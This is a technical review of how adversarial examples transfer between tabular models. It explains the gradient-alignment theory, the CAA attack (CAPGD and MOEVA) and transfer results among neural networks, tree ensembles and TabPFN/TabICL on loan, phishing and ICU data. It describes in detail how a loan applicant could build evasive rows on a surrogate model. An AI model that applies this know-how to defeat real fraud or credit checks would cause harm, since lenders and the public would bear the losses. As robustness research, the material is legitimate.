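# Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Models for Tabular Data, and How to Measure It Fairly

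## What is a transferred adversarial example, and what is different about tables?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained machine learning model misclassify it. Such an input often misleads other models too, including ones its maker has never had access to. Researchers call this transfer, or transferability. The first studies of it used images, but banks, hospitals and network operators hold much of their data in tables. Each row of a table is one case, such as a loan application, a patient or a network connection, and each column, or feature, records one fact about that case.

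This section introduces the vocabulary with an invented loan application. A lender's model predicts from six features whether an applicant will repay, and the lender rejects anyone the model expects to default. Every loan has 12 percent annual interest.

| Feature | Kind | Original row | Changed row | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | number | $42,000 | $43,500 | the applicant states it |
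| Loan amount | number | $15,000 | $14,000 | the applicant chooses it |
| Term | category, 36 or 60 months | 36 | 36 | the applicant chooses it |
| Monthly instalment | number | $498.21 | $465.00 | amount, term and interest rate |
| Open credit accounts | whole number | 9 | 9 | credit bureau |
| Total credit accounts | whole number | 21 | 21 | credit bureau |

The applicant, who is the attacker here, cannot look inside the lender's model. She trains her own model on records of past loans, checks that it also rejects her original row, and adjusts the row until her model approves it. She then applies with the adjusted row. Her model is the source model, which many papers call a surrogate or substitute, and the lender's is the target model. The example has transferred if the lender's model approves the adjusted row even though she would default.

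Let x be the original row, y its true class, f the source model and g the target model. The changed row x′ is an adversarial example for f when ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, and it transfers when g(x′) ≠ y as well. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the condition on f as the usual definition from image research. The definition assumes that the changed row has the same true class as the original, which matters more for a loan than for a photograph. The borrower above asks for $1,000 less, which already makes her a slightly better risk. If she had cut her request to $2,000, approval might be the right answer.

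A direct attack works on the target model itself. An attacker with full access can use the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to a small change in each feature. An attacker with less access can submit many versions of the row and observe the outputs. A pure transfer attack needs neither the target's gradients nor queries to it, although some attackers build examples on a source model and then refine them with a few queries to the target.

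### How large is a small change?

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. It is only meaningful when the features share a common scale, because otherwise a change of a few dollars in income would count for more than an extra credit account. Suppose we divide each feature by its range: $150,000 for income, $40,000 for the loan and $1,500 for the instalment. The three changes in the table are then 0.010, 0.025 and 0.022. The L0 norm is the number of altered features, which is 3. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, 0.025. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, which is about 0.035.

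For images, these norms are a fair stand-in for visibility, because every pixel has the same scale and anyone can look at the result. Tabular values have no perceptual structure, as Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, so looking at a changed row doesn't provide the same check. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of tabular neural networks, uses a default L2 budget of 0.5. On the invented scale above, that budget would let the applicant raise her stated income from $42,000 to $117,000, but not move from a 36-month to a 60-month term. Models usually receive a category as one-hot columns, one per option with a single 1 among zeros, so changing the category flips two columns, a change with an L2 size of √2, or about 1.41.

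The norms also don't measure how much a change alters an example's meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". The L0 norm of this change is 1, the minimum for any change, but the application has become a different one. Researchers have proposed other measures of how noticeable a change is, but Simonetto and colleagues stayed with L2 because nobody had yet compared those measures with human judgement.

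### Rules that a row must obey

A pixel can take any brightness, but a table mixes continuous numbers, whole numbers and categories, and each column has its own legal range. A gradient attack that treats every column as continuous will produce values such as 9.3 credit accounts, or a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. These values violate structural constraints, but the attacker can mostly repair them by rounding and clipping.

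Other rules tie columns together. Open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. The instalment must equal

amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where r is the monthly interest rate and t the term in months, and this is why the instalment in the changed row fell to $465.00 when the loan fell to $14,000. Had the attacker left it at $498.21, the file would have contradicted itself and a simple validity check could have stopped it before any model saw the row. Both rules come from Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, a benchmark for fraud and credit models that includes LCLD, a dataset of loans from the American lender Lending Club. When they ran a gradient attack that ignored the rules on LCLD, only about one in a thousand of the rows that changed the model's prediction was a valid loan file. The number and kind of such domain constraints vary a lot from one dataset to the next. Simonetto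 and colleagues list 14 for a table of phishing web addresses (a host name cannot be longer than the address that contains it) and 360 for a table of network traffic.

Tables can also have immutable features, which the attacker cannot change. The borrower controls her stated income and the loan's amount, purpose and term, but she cannot edit the credit bureau's records. In LCLD, Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 features as immutable because the lender controls them. Lenders may also compute features after the application arrives, such as the ratio of instalment to income. An attacker who does not know about these features cannot reproduce them in her own model or predict how her changes will affect them.

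Tables from finance and security also have imbalanced classes. In LCLD, every row is a loan that the lender granted, and about 20 percent of the borrowers later failed to repay, so a model that approves everyone is right about 80 percent of the time. In the network table, only 0.7 percent of rows are malicious. Attackers also want errors in only one direction, because a borrower gains nothing from turning an approval into a rejection. Many tabular experiments therefore attack only the rows of the critical class (the defaulters or the malicious connections). The "robust accuracy" from such an experiment is the share of those rows that the model still detects, which is recall rather than accuracy over all rows.

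### The models, and why trees give no usable gradient

Logistic regression is the simplest model in this literature. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so its decision boundary is flat. A plain neural network, or multilayer perceptron, stacks several layers of these weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them, so its boundary can bend.

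Specialists have also designed networks for tables, and five of them recur in the transfer experiments:

- TabTransformer uses self-attention, the mechanism behind language models, to represent each category in the light of the others.
- TabNet works in steps and picks a few features to attend to at each one.
- RLN (regularization learning network) learns how strongly to penalise the network's weights, which leaves a very sparse network.
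- STG (stochastic gates) learns switches that turn whole features on or off.
- VIME trains partly without labels, on the table's own values, before it learns the classification task.

A tree ensemble combines many decision trees. A random forest combines its trees' votes, while XGBoost and other gradient-boosted ensembles add trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before. A single tree is a series of conditions such as "income above $43,000", and every row that satisfies the same conditions lands in the same leaf and gets the same output. For the applicant with $42,000, the output stays the same if her income rises to $42,900, so the gradient is zero. The output jumps at $43,000, so the gradient does not exist there. Adding or averaging hundreds of trees makes the steps finer, but the gradient is still either zero or undefined.

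The standard ways of building adversarial examples fail on tree ensembles because the gradient is zero. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the model's loss, its numerical measure of error. Projected gradient descent repeats the move in smaller steps, returning to the permitted region after each. Neither method changes the input when the gradient is zero, so Zeng and colleagues don't count their gradient results on XGBoost as evidence of robustness. Lacking a gradient doesn't make a tree ensemble safer, since an attacker can search using only the model's outputs. CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack), the method in Simonetto and colleagues' benchmark, runs an evolutionary search of this kind after its gradient stage. An attacker can also compute the example on a source model that has gradients and hope it transfers, so transfer matters more in practice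 for tables than it would if everyone used neural networks.

Tabular foundation models are the newest family. TabPFN and TabICL are transformers pretrained on huge numbers of synthetic tables. To use one, the lender supplies labelled past loans together with the new application, and the model predicts the application's label in a single pass without updating its weights. The labelled loans, called the context, take the place of a training set. Since the model is a neural network, an attacker who has the weights and the context can compute gradients through it.

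Sources disagree on how far these models have replaced trees. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the model's developers, describes foundation models as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small to medium size. *TabICLv2* (2026) makes a more cautious claim, that deep models, pretrained or not, match or sometimes outperform boosted trees on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Zeng and colleagues still count boosted trees among the common choices in production. Security research lags behind the model releases. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked the second version of TabPFN and the first TabICL, but TabPFN has since reached version 3.5.

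### Origins in image research

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported the first transfer results, all on images. They searched for the smallest distortion that made a network misread a handwritten digit, then tested the distorted digits on other networks. In their hardest test, they trained networks on separate halves of a set of 60,000 images. Digits distorted to fool a network trained on one half produced error rates of 5.1 to 8.2 percent in networks trained on the other, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 percent for random noise of about the same strength. The distortions did transfer, but the effect was rather small. When they raised the distortion strength from about 0.06 to 0.1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the error rates rose to between 22 and 50 percent, while those for noise stayed below 3 percent. Even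 these first transfer results therefore can't be interpreted without their perturbation budgets.

Three years later Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the question to other kinds of model, again with handwritten digits. They separated transfer within a technique (one neural network to another) from transfer across techniques (a neural network to a decision tree). Logistic regressions trained on separate sets of 10,000 images shared more than 94 percent of their adversarial examples, and neural networks shared at least 49 percent. Transfer across techniques varied widely. A decision tree misclassified 87 percent of the examples made for a logistic regression, whereas the neural network misclassified only between 0.8 and about 12 percent of the examples made for the other models. They also found a way to attack a tree without gradients,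 by finding a nearby leaf of another class and changing only the features that lead there. These changes were about a tenth the size of the changes used against the other models, so the transfer rates for examples made for the tree are not comparable with the rest.

The second half of their work dealt with an attacker who has almost no data. Starting from 100 images, they had the target model label them, trained a substitute on those labels, used the substitute to choose more informative images, and repeated the process. After 800 queries, their logistic regression substitute produced examples that fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96 percent of the time and one hosted by Google 89 percent. The researchers had trained both targets themselves, as digit classifiers on the companies' services, and the attack could change every pixel by up to 30 percent of its range, so the percentages don't show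 how well it would work against a bank's model. The procedure does carry over to tables. However, neural substitutes matched the labels of a neural target on up to 89 percent of test images but those of a decision tree on no more than 63 percent, which is a problem for tables in particular.

### What transfer means for a defender

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes two ways to attack a model that the attacker has never seen, such as a lender's. She can train a source model on her own data and make adversarial examples against it, though whether they transfer to the target depends partly on luck. Or, if the target answers queries, she can train a model to imitate it, and putting more effort into a closer imitation raises her success rate.

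For loans, the first way is easy. Anyone can download Lending Club's records, and the LCLD dataset alone holds 1.2 million loans. Foundation models make it easier still, because the attacker needs only some labelled rows for the context and doesn't have to train a model. Djilani and colleagues found that examples built on foundation models transferred about as well as those from conventional source models, and in some cases better. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, cites a figure of 94 percent for transfer from a logistic regression to a random forest in card-fraud detection. That figure is second-hand and covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that a simple source model may be enough, since logistic regression is about the easiest model to train.

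Query limits do not prevent this kind of attack, since the attacker may send the lender nothing before the finished application. Keeping the model secret still helps somewhat when it depends on internally computed features or on bureau records that she cannot alter. She also cannot know in advance whether her own row will transfer, and unlike a researcher with ten thousand test digits, she may have only one application to try.

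## Why does an example that fools one model fool another?

Two models trained for the same task often react alike to the same change to a row of data. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a formula for how much a transferred example raises the target's loss, and tests it on handwritten digits and Android malware. Other researchers have looked at the shape of the data, or at the patterns models learn from it, to try to explain why the models react alike.

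### Comparing the two gradients

At the row x, the source's loss has gradient s and the target's loss has gradient t. If the attacker changes the row by a small amount d, the target's loss rises by approximately the inner product d · t, which is the change in each feature times the target's gradient for that feature, summed over all features.

The attacker can't see t, so she raises the source's loss instead. With an L2 budget of ε, the fastest way is to spend the whole budget in the direction of s:

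d = ε s / ‖s‖

The target's loss then rises by approximately

d · t = ε (s · t) / ‖s‖ = ε ‖t‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack would move along t and raise the loss by ε‖t‖, so the transferred attack has cos θ times the effect of the direct one. The length of the source's gradient cancels out.

Two quantities therefore matter to a first approximation. One is ‖t‖, the size of the target's gradient, which also determines how vulnerable the target is to a direct attack. The other is cos θ, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. At an alignment of 1, the transferred attack is as good as a direct one. At 0 it has no first-order effect, and below 0 it makes the target more confident in the right answer. Raising the loss causes an error only if the row crosses the target's decision boundary, so the outcome also depends on how far from the boundary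 the row started.

The third factor is the variability of the source's loss surface. A real attack takes many steps, and a flexible model's surface has many local peaks where the attack can stop. Some of those peaks exist only because of the particular rows in the source's training sample. To measure this variability, Demontis and colleagues train the source on several samples from the same population, record its loss ℓ at the same point each time, and take the variance, E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])². If the variance is high, the attack may well have climbed a peak that the target doesn't have.

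Gradient size and variability are comparable only between models from the same learning algorithm. Doubling every weight and the intercept of a linear classifier doubles the gradient of its score but changes none of its predictions. In the digit experiments, a weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model. Alignment avoids this problem because a cosine does not depend on length. An attacker cannot compute it, though, because she does not have the target's gradient.

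The formula also implies that a transferred attack can't do better than a direct attack on the target, but this holds only while the loss is close to linear. On an irregular loss surface, a direct attack can get stuck, and Demontis and colleagues note that an attack computed on a smoother source model sometimes does better.

### A worked example with two linear models

Suppose that two lenders each score applicants on two features, the loan amount and the applicant's stated existing debt, both scaled. A positive score means rejection. The source model gives the features weights of 2 and 1, and the target gives them weights of 1 and 2. The gradient of a linear score is just its weights, so the approximation becomes exact if we follow the score instead of the loss. The cosine between the two models is

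(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8.

With an L2 budget of 0.3, a direct attack lowers the amount by 0.134 and the debt by 0.268, so the target's score falls by 0.134 + 2 × 0.268 = 0.671. The attack computed on the source lowers the amount by 0.268 and the debt by 0.134, so the target's score falls by 0.268 + 2 × 0.134 = 0.537, or 0.8 times as much. An applicant whose original score is 0.55 would be approved with the direct attack, but the transferred attack would leave the score 0.013 too high.

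The direct attack needs a budget of 0.246 to succeed on this row, while the transferred attack needs 0.307. For the same two models and applicant, an experiment with a budget of 0.35 would record a successful transfer, and one with a budget of 0.30 would record a failure.

The norm matters as well as the budget. Demontis and colleagues derive the best change for the L-infinity norm and for the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. Applied to the two lenders, their solutions give the following results:

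| Norm for the budget of 0.3 | Reductions computed on the source (amount, debt) | Fall in target's score, transferred attack | Fall in target's score, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.268, 0.134 | 0.537 | 0.671 |
| L-infinity | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| L1 | 0.3, 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Under L-infinity, the attacker moves every feature by the full amount, so she only needs the signs of the target's weights, which here are the same in both models. Under L1, she puts the whole perturbation on the feature with the largest weight, which is a different feature in each model. Adversarial examples therefore transfer perfectly between these two models under L-infinity, but at half strength under L1. An immutable feature can also change the result, because only the features the attacker can move matter.

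Image research offers some evidence that compatibility between models depends on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), one attack's success depended more on whether the two detectors shared a network architecture, while another's depended more on whether they shared pretraining and training data. The study did not measure gradients, so linking these results to gradient alignment is an interpretation. According to the study, a low transfer rate may also come from a poorly matched source rather than a robust target. The second lender's model is an example, since it withstands the transferred attack but fails against the direct one.

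### Tests on malware data

DREBIN is a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is a row of binary features, such as whether it has a certain permission or contains a certain suspicious web address. Most entries are 0. Of the datasets Demontis and colleagues used, DREBIN is the closest to an ordinary table, but it has no continuous columns and none of the arithmetic rules found in a loan file.

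The researchers kept the 5,000 most informative of roughly a million features and attacked 1,000 malicious apps. The attack could add up to 30 features to each app but not remove any, because removing code might break the malware. An attack counted as successful if the target model failed to flag the app at a threshold that flagged 0.5 percent of legitimate apps.

The source models came from five learning algorithms: logistic regression, a ridge classifier (a linear model fitted by least squares), a linear support vector machine (SVM, which places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest rows of either class), an SVM with a curved boundary, and a neural network. Each algorithm was trained with weak and with strong regularisation, which is a penalty that keeps a model smooth. Random forests served only as targets.

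Alignment predicted transfer well on the digits and less well on the DREBIN malware data. The measure of transfer for each pair of models was the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under a direct attack. This ratio had a correlation with the cosine of 0.91 on digits and 0.69 on malware, which leaves about half of the variation on malware unexplained. One likely reason is that the cosine formula applies to the L2 norm, but the malware attack used L1. Another is that the formula relies on an approximation that assumes small changes, but a binary feature can only change from 0 to 1, which is a large change. Both problems would also arise with the one-hot columns of a loan table.

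Model complexity had opposite effects on targets and sources. The table below gives the percentage of malicious apps that went undetected. The last two columns are averages over all twelve targets, including the forests.

| Learning algorithm | Direct attack, 5 added features: weak regularisation | Direct attack: strong regularisation | Used as source, 30 added features: weak regularisation | Used as source: strong regularisation |
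|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 98 | 27 | 43 | 62 |
| Logistic regression | 84 | 57 | 53 | 64 |
| Ridge classifier | 99 | 34 | 25 | 44 |
| Curved SVM | 49 | 17 | 51 | 62 |
| Neural network | 57 | 35 | 58 | 62 |

Strong regularisation shrinks the gradients, which made every model harder to attack directly, as expected from the formula. It also made every model a better source of transferable examples. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to a smoother, more stable loss surface, whose gradients align better with those of other models. The differences were statistically significant for all five algorithms over ten repetitions, but the neural network's gain as a source was only four percentage points.

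Smoother source models also take larger changes to fool. One digit had to be changed by 1.7 to fool the strongly regularised linear SVM, but by only 0.45 to fool the weakly regularised one. If each attack stopped as soon as it fooled its source, attacks on smoother sources would make larger changes, which might transfer better simply because they are larger. Demontis and colleagues instead gave every attack the same budget and had it look for the most confident error within that budget.

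"Complexity" in these experiments means weak regularisation within a single algorithm, so the results don't show that a simple kind of model makes a better source than a complex kind. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that directions that fool certain two-layer neural networks also fool linear classifiers, but that the converse need not hold, which is closer to the opposite claim. On DREBIN, the strongly regularised logistic regression averaged 64 percent and the strongly regularised network 62, which doesn't favour either kind of model.

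More recent work looks at adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples to resist them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained image networks transfer better than those made on ordinary ones, because the adversarially trained networks respond to broader patterns that other models also use. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), ordinary classifiers had almost no similarity in where they were sensitive to attack, while adversarially trained ones were consistently similar, and transfer was strong only among the adversarially trained models. Both findings fit the alignment account and suggest that if several lenders adopted the same defence, their models' remaining weaknesses might become more alike, though neither result comes from loan data.

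### Shared directions in the data

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many different ways of fooling one model also fool a second. They looked for sets of changes, all at right angles to one another, that each fool the source model. If a change needs a cosine of at least α with the gradient to fool the model, such a set can contain at most 1/α² changes. For a row where a cosine of 0.2 is enough, the limit is 25.

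On digits, they found an average of 44 such directions for a plain neural network, and 25 of these also fooled a deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are designed for images, the averages were only 15 and 2. Perpendicular directions don't work well with binary features, so for DREBIN they grouped the most influential features into separate sets of at most ten and flipped one set at a time. At least one set fooled the source model for 89 percent of apps. On average, 42 sets fooled the source, and 22 of those also fooled the target. Flipping ten random features caused no more errors than leaving the app alone. They did not check that all the altered malware would still work as malware, so some of these changes may be useless to an attacker.

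Tramèr and colleagues explain the overlap in what fools two models by how close their decision boundaries are. For two neural networks trained on digits, the average distance from an image to the source model's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, while the average distance between the source and target models' boundaries was only 0.32. An attack that goes slightly past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second. The distances for DREBIN showed the same pattern, but Tramèr and colleagues let the binary features take fractional values when measuring them, so some of the distances pass through feature values that no real app can have.

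The boundaries may be close partly because any model that has learned to separate two classes is likely to respond to the difference between their average rows. This difference gives a direction that depends only on the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted inputs along this direction, towards the opposite class, without using a source model. When the task was to tell 3s from 7s, the accuracy of a linear model fell from 98 to 39 percent and that of a plain neural network from 99 to 43 percent. The accuracy of a convolutional network fell only to 76 percent.

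They repeated the test on DREBIN, where their models had started with accuracy above 94 percent. Changing an average of fewer than ten of the 1,000 features lowered accuracy to 65 percent for the linear model and 72 percent for the neural network. An attacker who knows only the average legitimate app and the average malicious one can therefore reduce a model's accuracy considerably. In the loan example, she would only need to know how the average borrower who repaid differs from the average one who defaulted.

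The researchers also proved that the shift must fool a model some of the time if the model's final layer aligns with the difference between the class averages and its earlier layers largely preserve the shift. The convolutional network violated the second condition and still misclassified 24 percent of the shifted digits, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

They then built a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98 percent accurate, and over 60 percent of adversarial examples transferred between them. Next they altered two pixels at the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Neither pixel predicts the digit alone, but their product predicts it perfectly. A linear model cannot use this exclusive-or (XOR)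 pattern, so it kept relying on the digit's shape, while the quadratic model relied on the product. Both models remained easy to fool, but adversarial examples no longer transferred between them. To fool both, an attacker had to combine the change that fooled the linear model with the one that fooled the quadratic model.

This construction shows that two accurate but fragile models need not share adversarial examples. It used images, but it relies on an interaction between two features, which is common in tabular data. A logistic regression misses such an interaction unless someone adds the product as a feature, while a decision tree can represent it with two successive splits. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset has an interaction strong enough to block transfer.

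### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) also traces transfer to the data, but to patterns that can be much finer than a difference between averages. It defines a feature as any function h that turns an input into a number, so a feature may be one column or a combination of many. Let the class y be +1 or −1, and scale h to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if the average of y · h(x) is above zero, meaning that it correlates with the class. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each row. A useful feature is non-robust if its average falls below zero under attack. A model gains accuracy by relying on such a feature, but an attacker can manipulate it to mislead the model.

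Whether a feature is robust depends on both the data and what the attacker is allowed to change. Suppose the average of y · h(x) for a column is 0.2. An attacker who can move the column by 0.1 reduces the average to 0.1, so the feature is robust. If she can move it by 0.3, the average falls to −0.1 and the feature is non-robust. If the column is immutable, the feature is robust at any budget.

If such fragile features exist in the data, separately trained models will tend to learn the same ones, and an example that exploits them will transfer. To show that they exist, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard image set with ten classes, and assigned each class a wrong label. They changed each image slightly until a trained network gave it the wrong label, and then trained new networks on the altered images with those labels. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. The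 new networks still classified 43.7 percent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training. The small changes must therefore have carried information about the real classes.

To test the link to transfer, they trained five network designs on a mislabelled set of this kind, built with the network ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training. This result is expected if the explanation is right, but it is a correlation over only five designs, all image networks.

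Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer and found that a new model could learn nothing useful from them. His result supports Ilyas and colleagues' account of transfer, but it also means that fragile features do not cause all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite his work and accept that other causes are possible.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the debate, reports that several research groups, some of them sceptical at first, replicated and extended the experimental results. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to the interpretation of those results and proposes calling a feature truly useful only if it helps under several kinds of training. This objection matters less for transfer between two ordinary classifiers, because relying on the same pattern is enough for an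 example to fool both.

None of this evidence comes from tables. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, uses the idea to explain why attacks transfer between different kinds of security models, but it offers an argument rather than an experiment. The relabelling experiment would be easy to repeat on loan data. A researcher would alter the records of defaulters until a source model approved them, label them as repaid, and do the opposite for borrowers who repaid. The researcher would then train a new model on these rows and test whether it could still predict real defaults. The result on images is a weak guide to what this test would find, because a table with few columns may hold far fewer fragile patterns than an image with thousands of pixels.

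The three explanations are compatible. Class averages and fragile features may explain why two models' gradients point in the same direction. In the XOR construction, the models learn different features and their gradients diverge. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reviews several other accounts of failed transfer and finds that they also reduce to some mismatch in the models' internal geometry.

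### Where the gradient account stops

Because a decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, the formula wrongly predicts that no example will ever transfer to a tree. In the digit experiments of Papernot and colleagues, an SVM misclassified 91 percent of the examples made for a logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified almost as many. If the source is a tree, the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

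The formula fails because it describes very small changes, whereas a real attack makes a finite change, which can carry the row over a threshold. Suppose two trees look only at an applicant's scaled income, which is 0.48. The source tree approves anyone above 0.50, and the target tree approves anyone above 0.55.

| Stated income | Source tree (splits at 0.50) | Target tree (splits at 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
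| 0.48 | reject | reject |
| 0.51 | approve | reject |
| 0.56 | approve | approve |

An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops at 0.51 and does not transfer, although both trees use the same feature in the same direction. If the trees swap roles, the attack stops at 0.56 and fools both. Transfer between these trees is therefore asymmetric, while the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the source. The attacker could overshoot the source's threshold to make transfer more likely, but that uses up budget, and she doesn't know how far she needs to go. Overshooting doesn't help if the target splits on a different column.

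An ensemble smooths out the thresholds of its individual trees. If 100 trees each approve applicants above some income, and those thresholds are spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.60, then each 0.01 rise in income within that range adds about ten votes for approval. The average slope over a step the size of the perturbation budget could stand in for the gradient. Demontis and colleagues did not try this and left random forests out of their alignment measurements.

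The researchers attacked the forests with examples made for other models, and the results differed sharply between the two datasets. On digits, with an L2 budget of 1, the forests' error rose from 2 percent to between 43 and 54 percent, whichever model the examples came from. The researchers found thresholds very close to zero in the trees. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because an L2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, it is likely to cross some threshold on nearly every path through the trees. An error rate near one half would also fit an attack that flips most digits of one class and few of the other, since it is easier to raise a pixel slightly above zero than to lower every inked pixel to zero.

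On DREBIN, the same kind of model was hard to fool. With 30 added features, the forests missed at most 15 percent of the malicious apps, compared with 5 percent before the attack. They missed only 2 to 3 percent of the examples made for the weakly regularised ridge classifier, fewer than before the attack. Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to the L1 attack, which changes so few features that it is unlikely to affect all the trees. A loan applicant who can edit only three or four columns is more like the malware writer, whereas an attack that slightly changes dozens of continuous columns at once is closer to the one on digits.

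## How well do attacks transfer between neural networks, tree ensembles and tabular foundation models?

The experiments behind the gradient account used handwritten digits or binary malware features, and none included boosted trees or a foundation model. Djilani and colleagues attacked all three families on ordinary tables with mixed feature types. They made adversarial examples on each of nine models and tested them on the other eight. The nine models were the five specialised networks (RLN, STG, TabNet, TabTransformer and VIME), a random forest, XGBoost, TabPFN v2 and the first version of TabICL.

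They repeated the experiment on three datasets. LCLD contains Lending Club loans, with 28 features. URL contains 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing, with 63 features. WIDS contains the records of 91,713 intensive care patients, of whom 8.6 percent died, with 186 features. The foundation models could take only 10,000 labelled rows as context, while the other models trained on the full training sets (915,000 loans for LCLD).

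Djilani and colleagues used the CAA attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. It altered only records of defaulters, phishing addresses and patients who died, so every result measures recall. They ran each attack with five random seeds, saved the adversarial examples and tested them on the other models. Attacking a foundation model directly took about an hour on a graphics processor, whereas testing saved examples took almost no time.

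### How CAA makes an example

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, built CAA from a fast gradient attack, CAPGD, and a slower evolutionary search, MOEVA. CAPGD is projected gradient descent adapted to tables with rules. Each rule ω has a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, the penalty could be the number of excess accounts. CAPGD tries to raise

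L′(x) = loss(x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

so a change that misleads the model gains less if it also breaks a rule. Each iteration moves from the current row xₖ to the next in two steps:

z = P(xₖ + η ∇L′(xₖ))

xₖ₊₁ = R(P(xₖ + 0.75 (z − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)))

The first line takes a step of size η up the gradient, and P brings the row back inside the budget if the step leaves it. The second line combines three quarters of that step with a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the attack from changing direction too abruptly. The repair operator, R, recalculates any column that a rule defines exactly in terms of other columns. For example, if a step lowers the invented borrower's loan to $14,000, R sets her instalment to $465.00. R cannot repair an inequality such as the one on open accounts, so CAPGD relies on the penalty there.

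The step size η starts at twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, CAPGD halves it if fewer than 75 percent of the recent steps raised L′, or if the best value of L′ has not improved since the last checkpoint. The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget, because the original may be surrounded by rows that break the rules. An earlier version without these features reduced TabTransformer's recall on URL only from 93.6 to 91.9 percent, while CAPGD reduced it to 10.9 percent.

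MOEVA then attacks the rows on which CAPGD failed. For each one, it keeps a population of altered copies, recombines and mutates them, and selects the best for the next generation. It tries to minimize the predicted probability of the true class, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty. These objectives conflict, so the search keeps candidates with different trade-offs between them.

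The two stages, CAPGD and MOEVA, find different examples. Simonetto and colleagues compared three attacks on five networks and four datasets. CAPGD was the only attack to succeed on 477 rows, and MOEVA was the only one to succeed on another 953. On the network traffic dataset, which has 360 rules, CAPGD did not lower any network's recall, while MOEVA lowered TabNet's from 96.1 percent to zero.

CAPGD, the gradient stage of CAA, cannot run on a random forest or XGBoost, so for these models CAA consists only of MOEVA, the search stage. On LCLD, almost all of the examples made on RLN come from CAPGD, while all of those made on XGBoost come from MOEVA. If RLN's examples transfer better, the reason could be the model or the attack.

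### Results on loans

The table below covers six of the nine models on LCLD. Each row is a source and each column is a target. Each number is the percentage of defaulters that the target still detects. Direct attacks are in bold.

| Source | RLN | VIME | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFN | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.1 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| RLN | **0.0** | 7.9 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 19.9 | 22.6 |
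| VIME | 7.6 | **2.8** | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| Random forest | 40.3 | 53.4 | **27.5** | 42.1 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
| XGBoost | 30.3 | 50.7 | 39.2 | **10.3** | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| TabPFN | 24.7 | 47.5 | 30.8 | 32.7 | **9.2** | 22.7 |
| TabICL | 32.9 | 55.5 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 26.0 | **10.1** |

On these loans, adversarial examples crafted on a VIME network leave each of the other five models detecting about 10 percent of defaulters or fewer, whether the model is a network, a tree ensemble or a foundation model. An attacker could not know beforehand that VIME was the right model to train.

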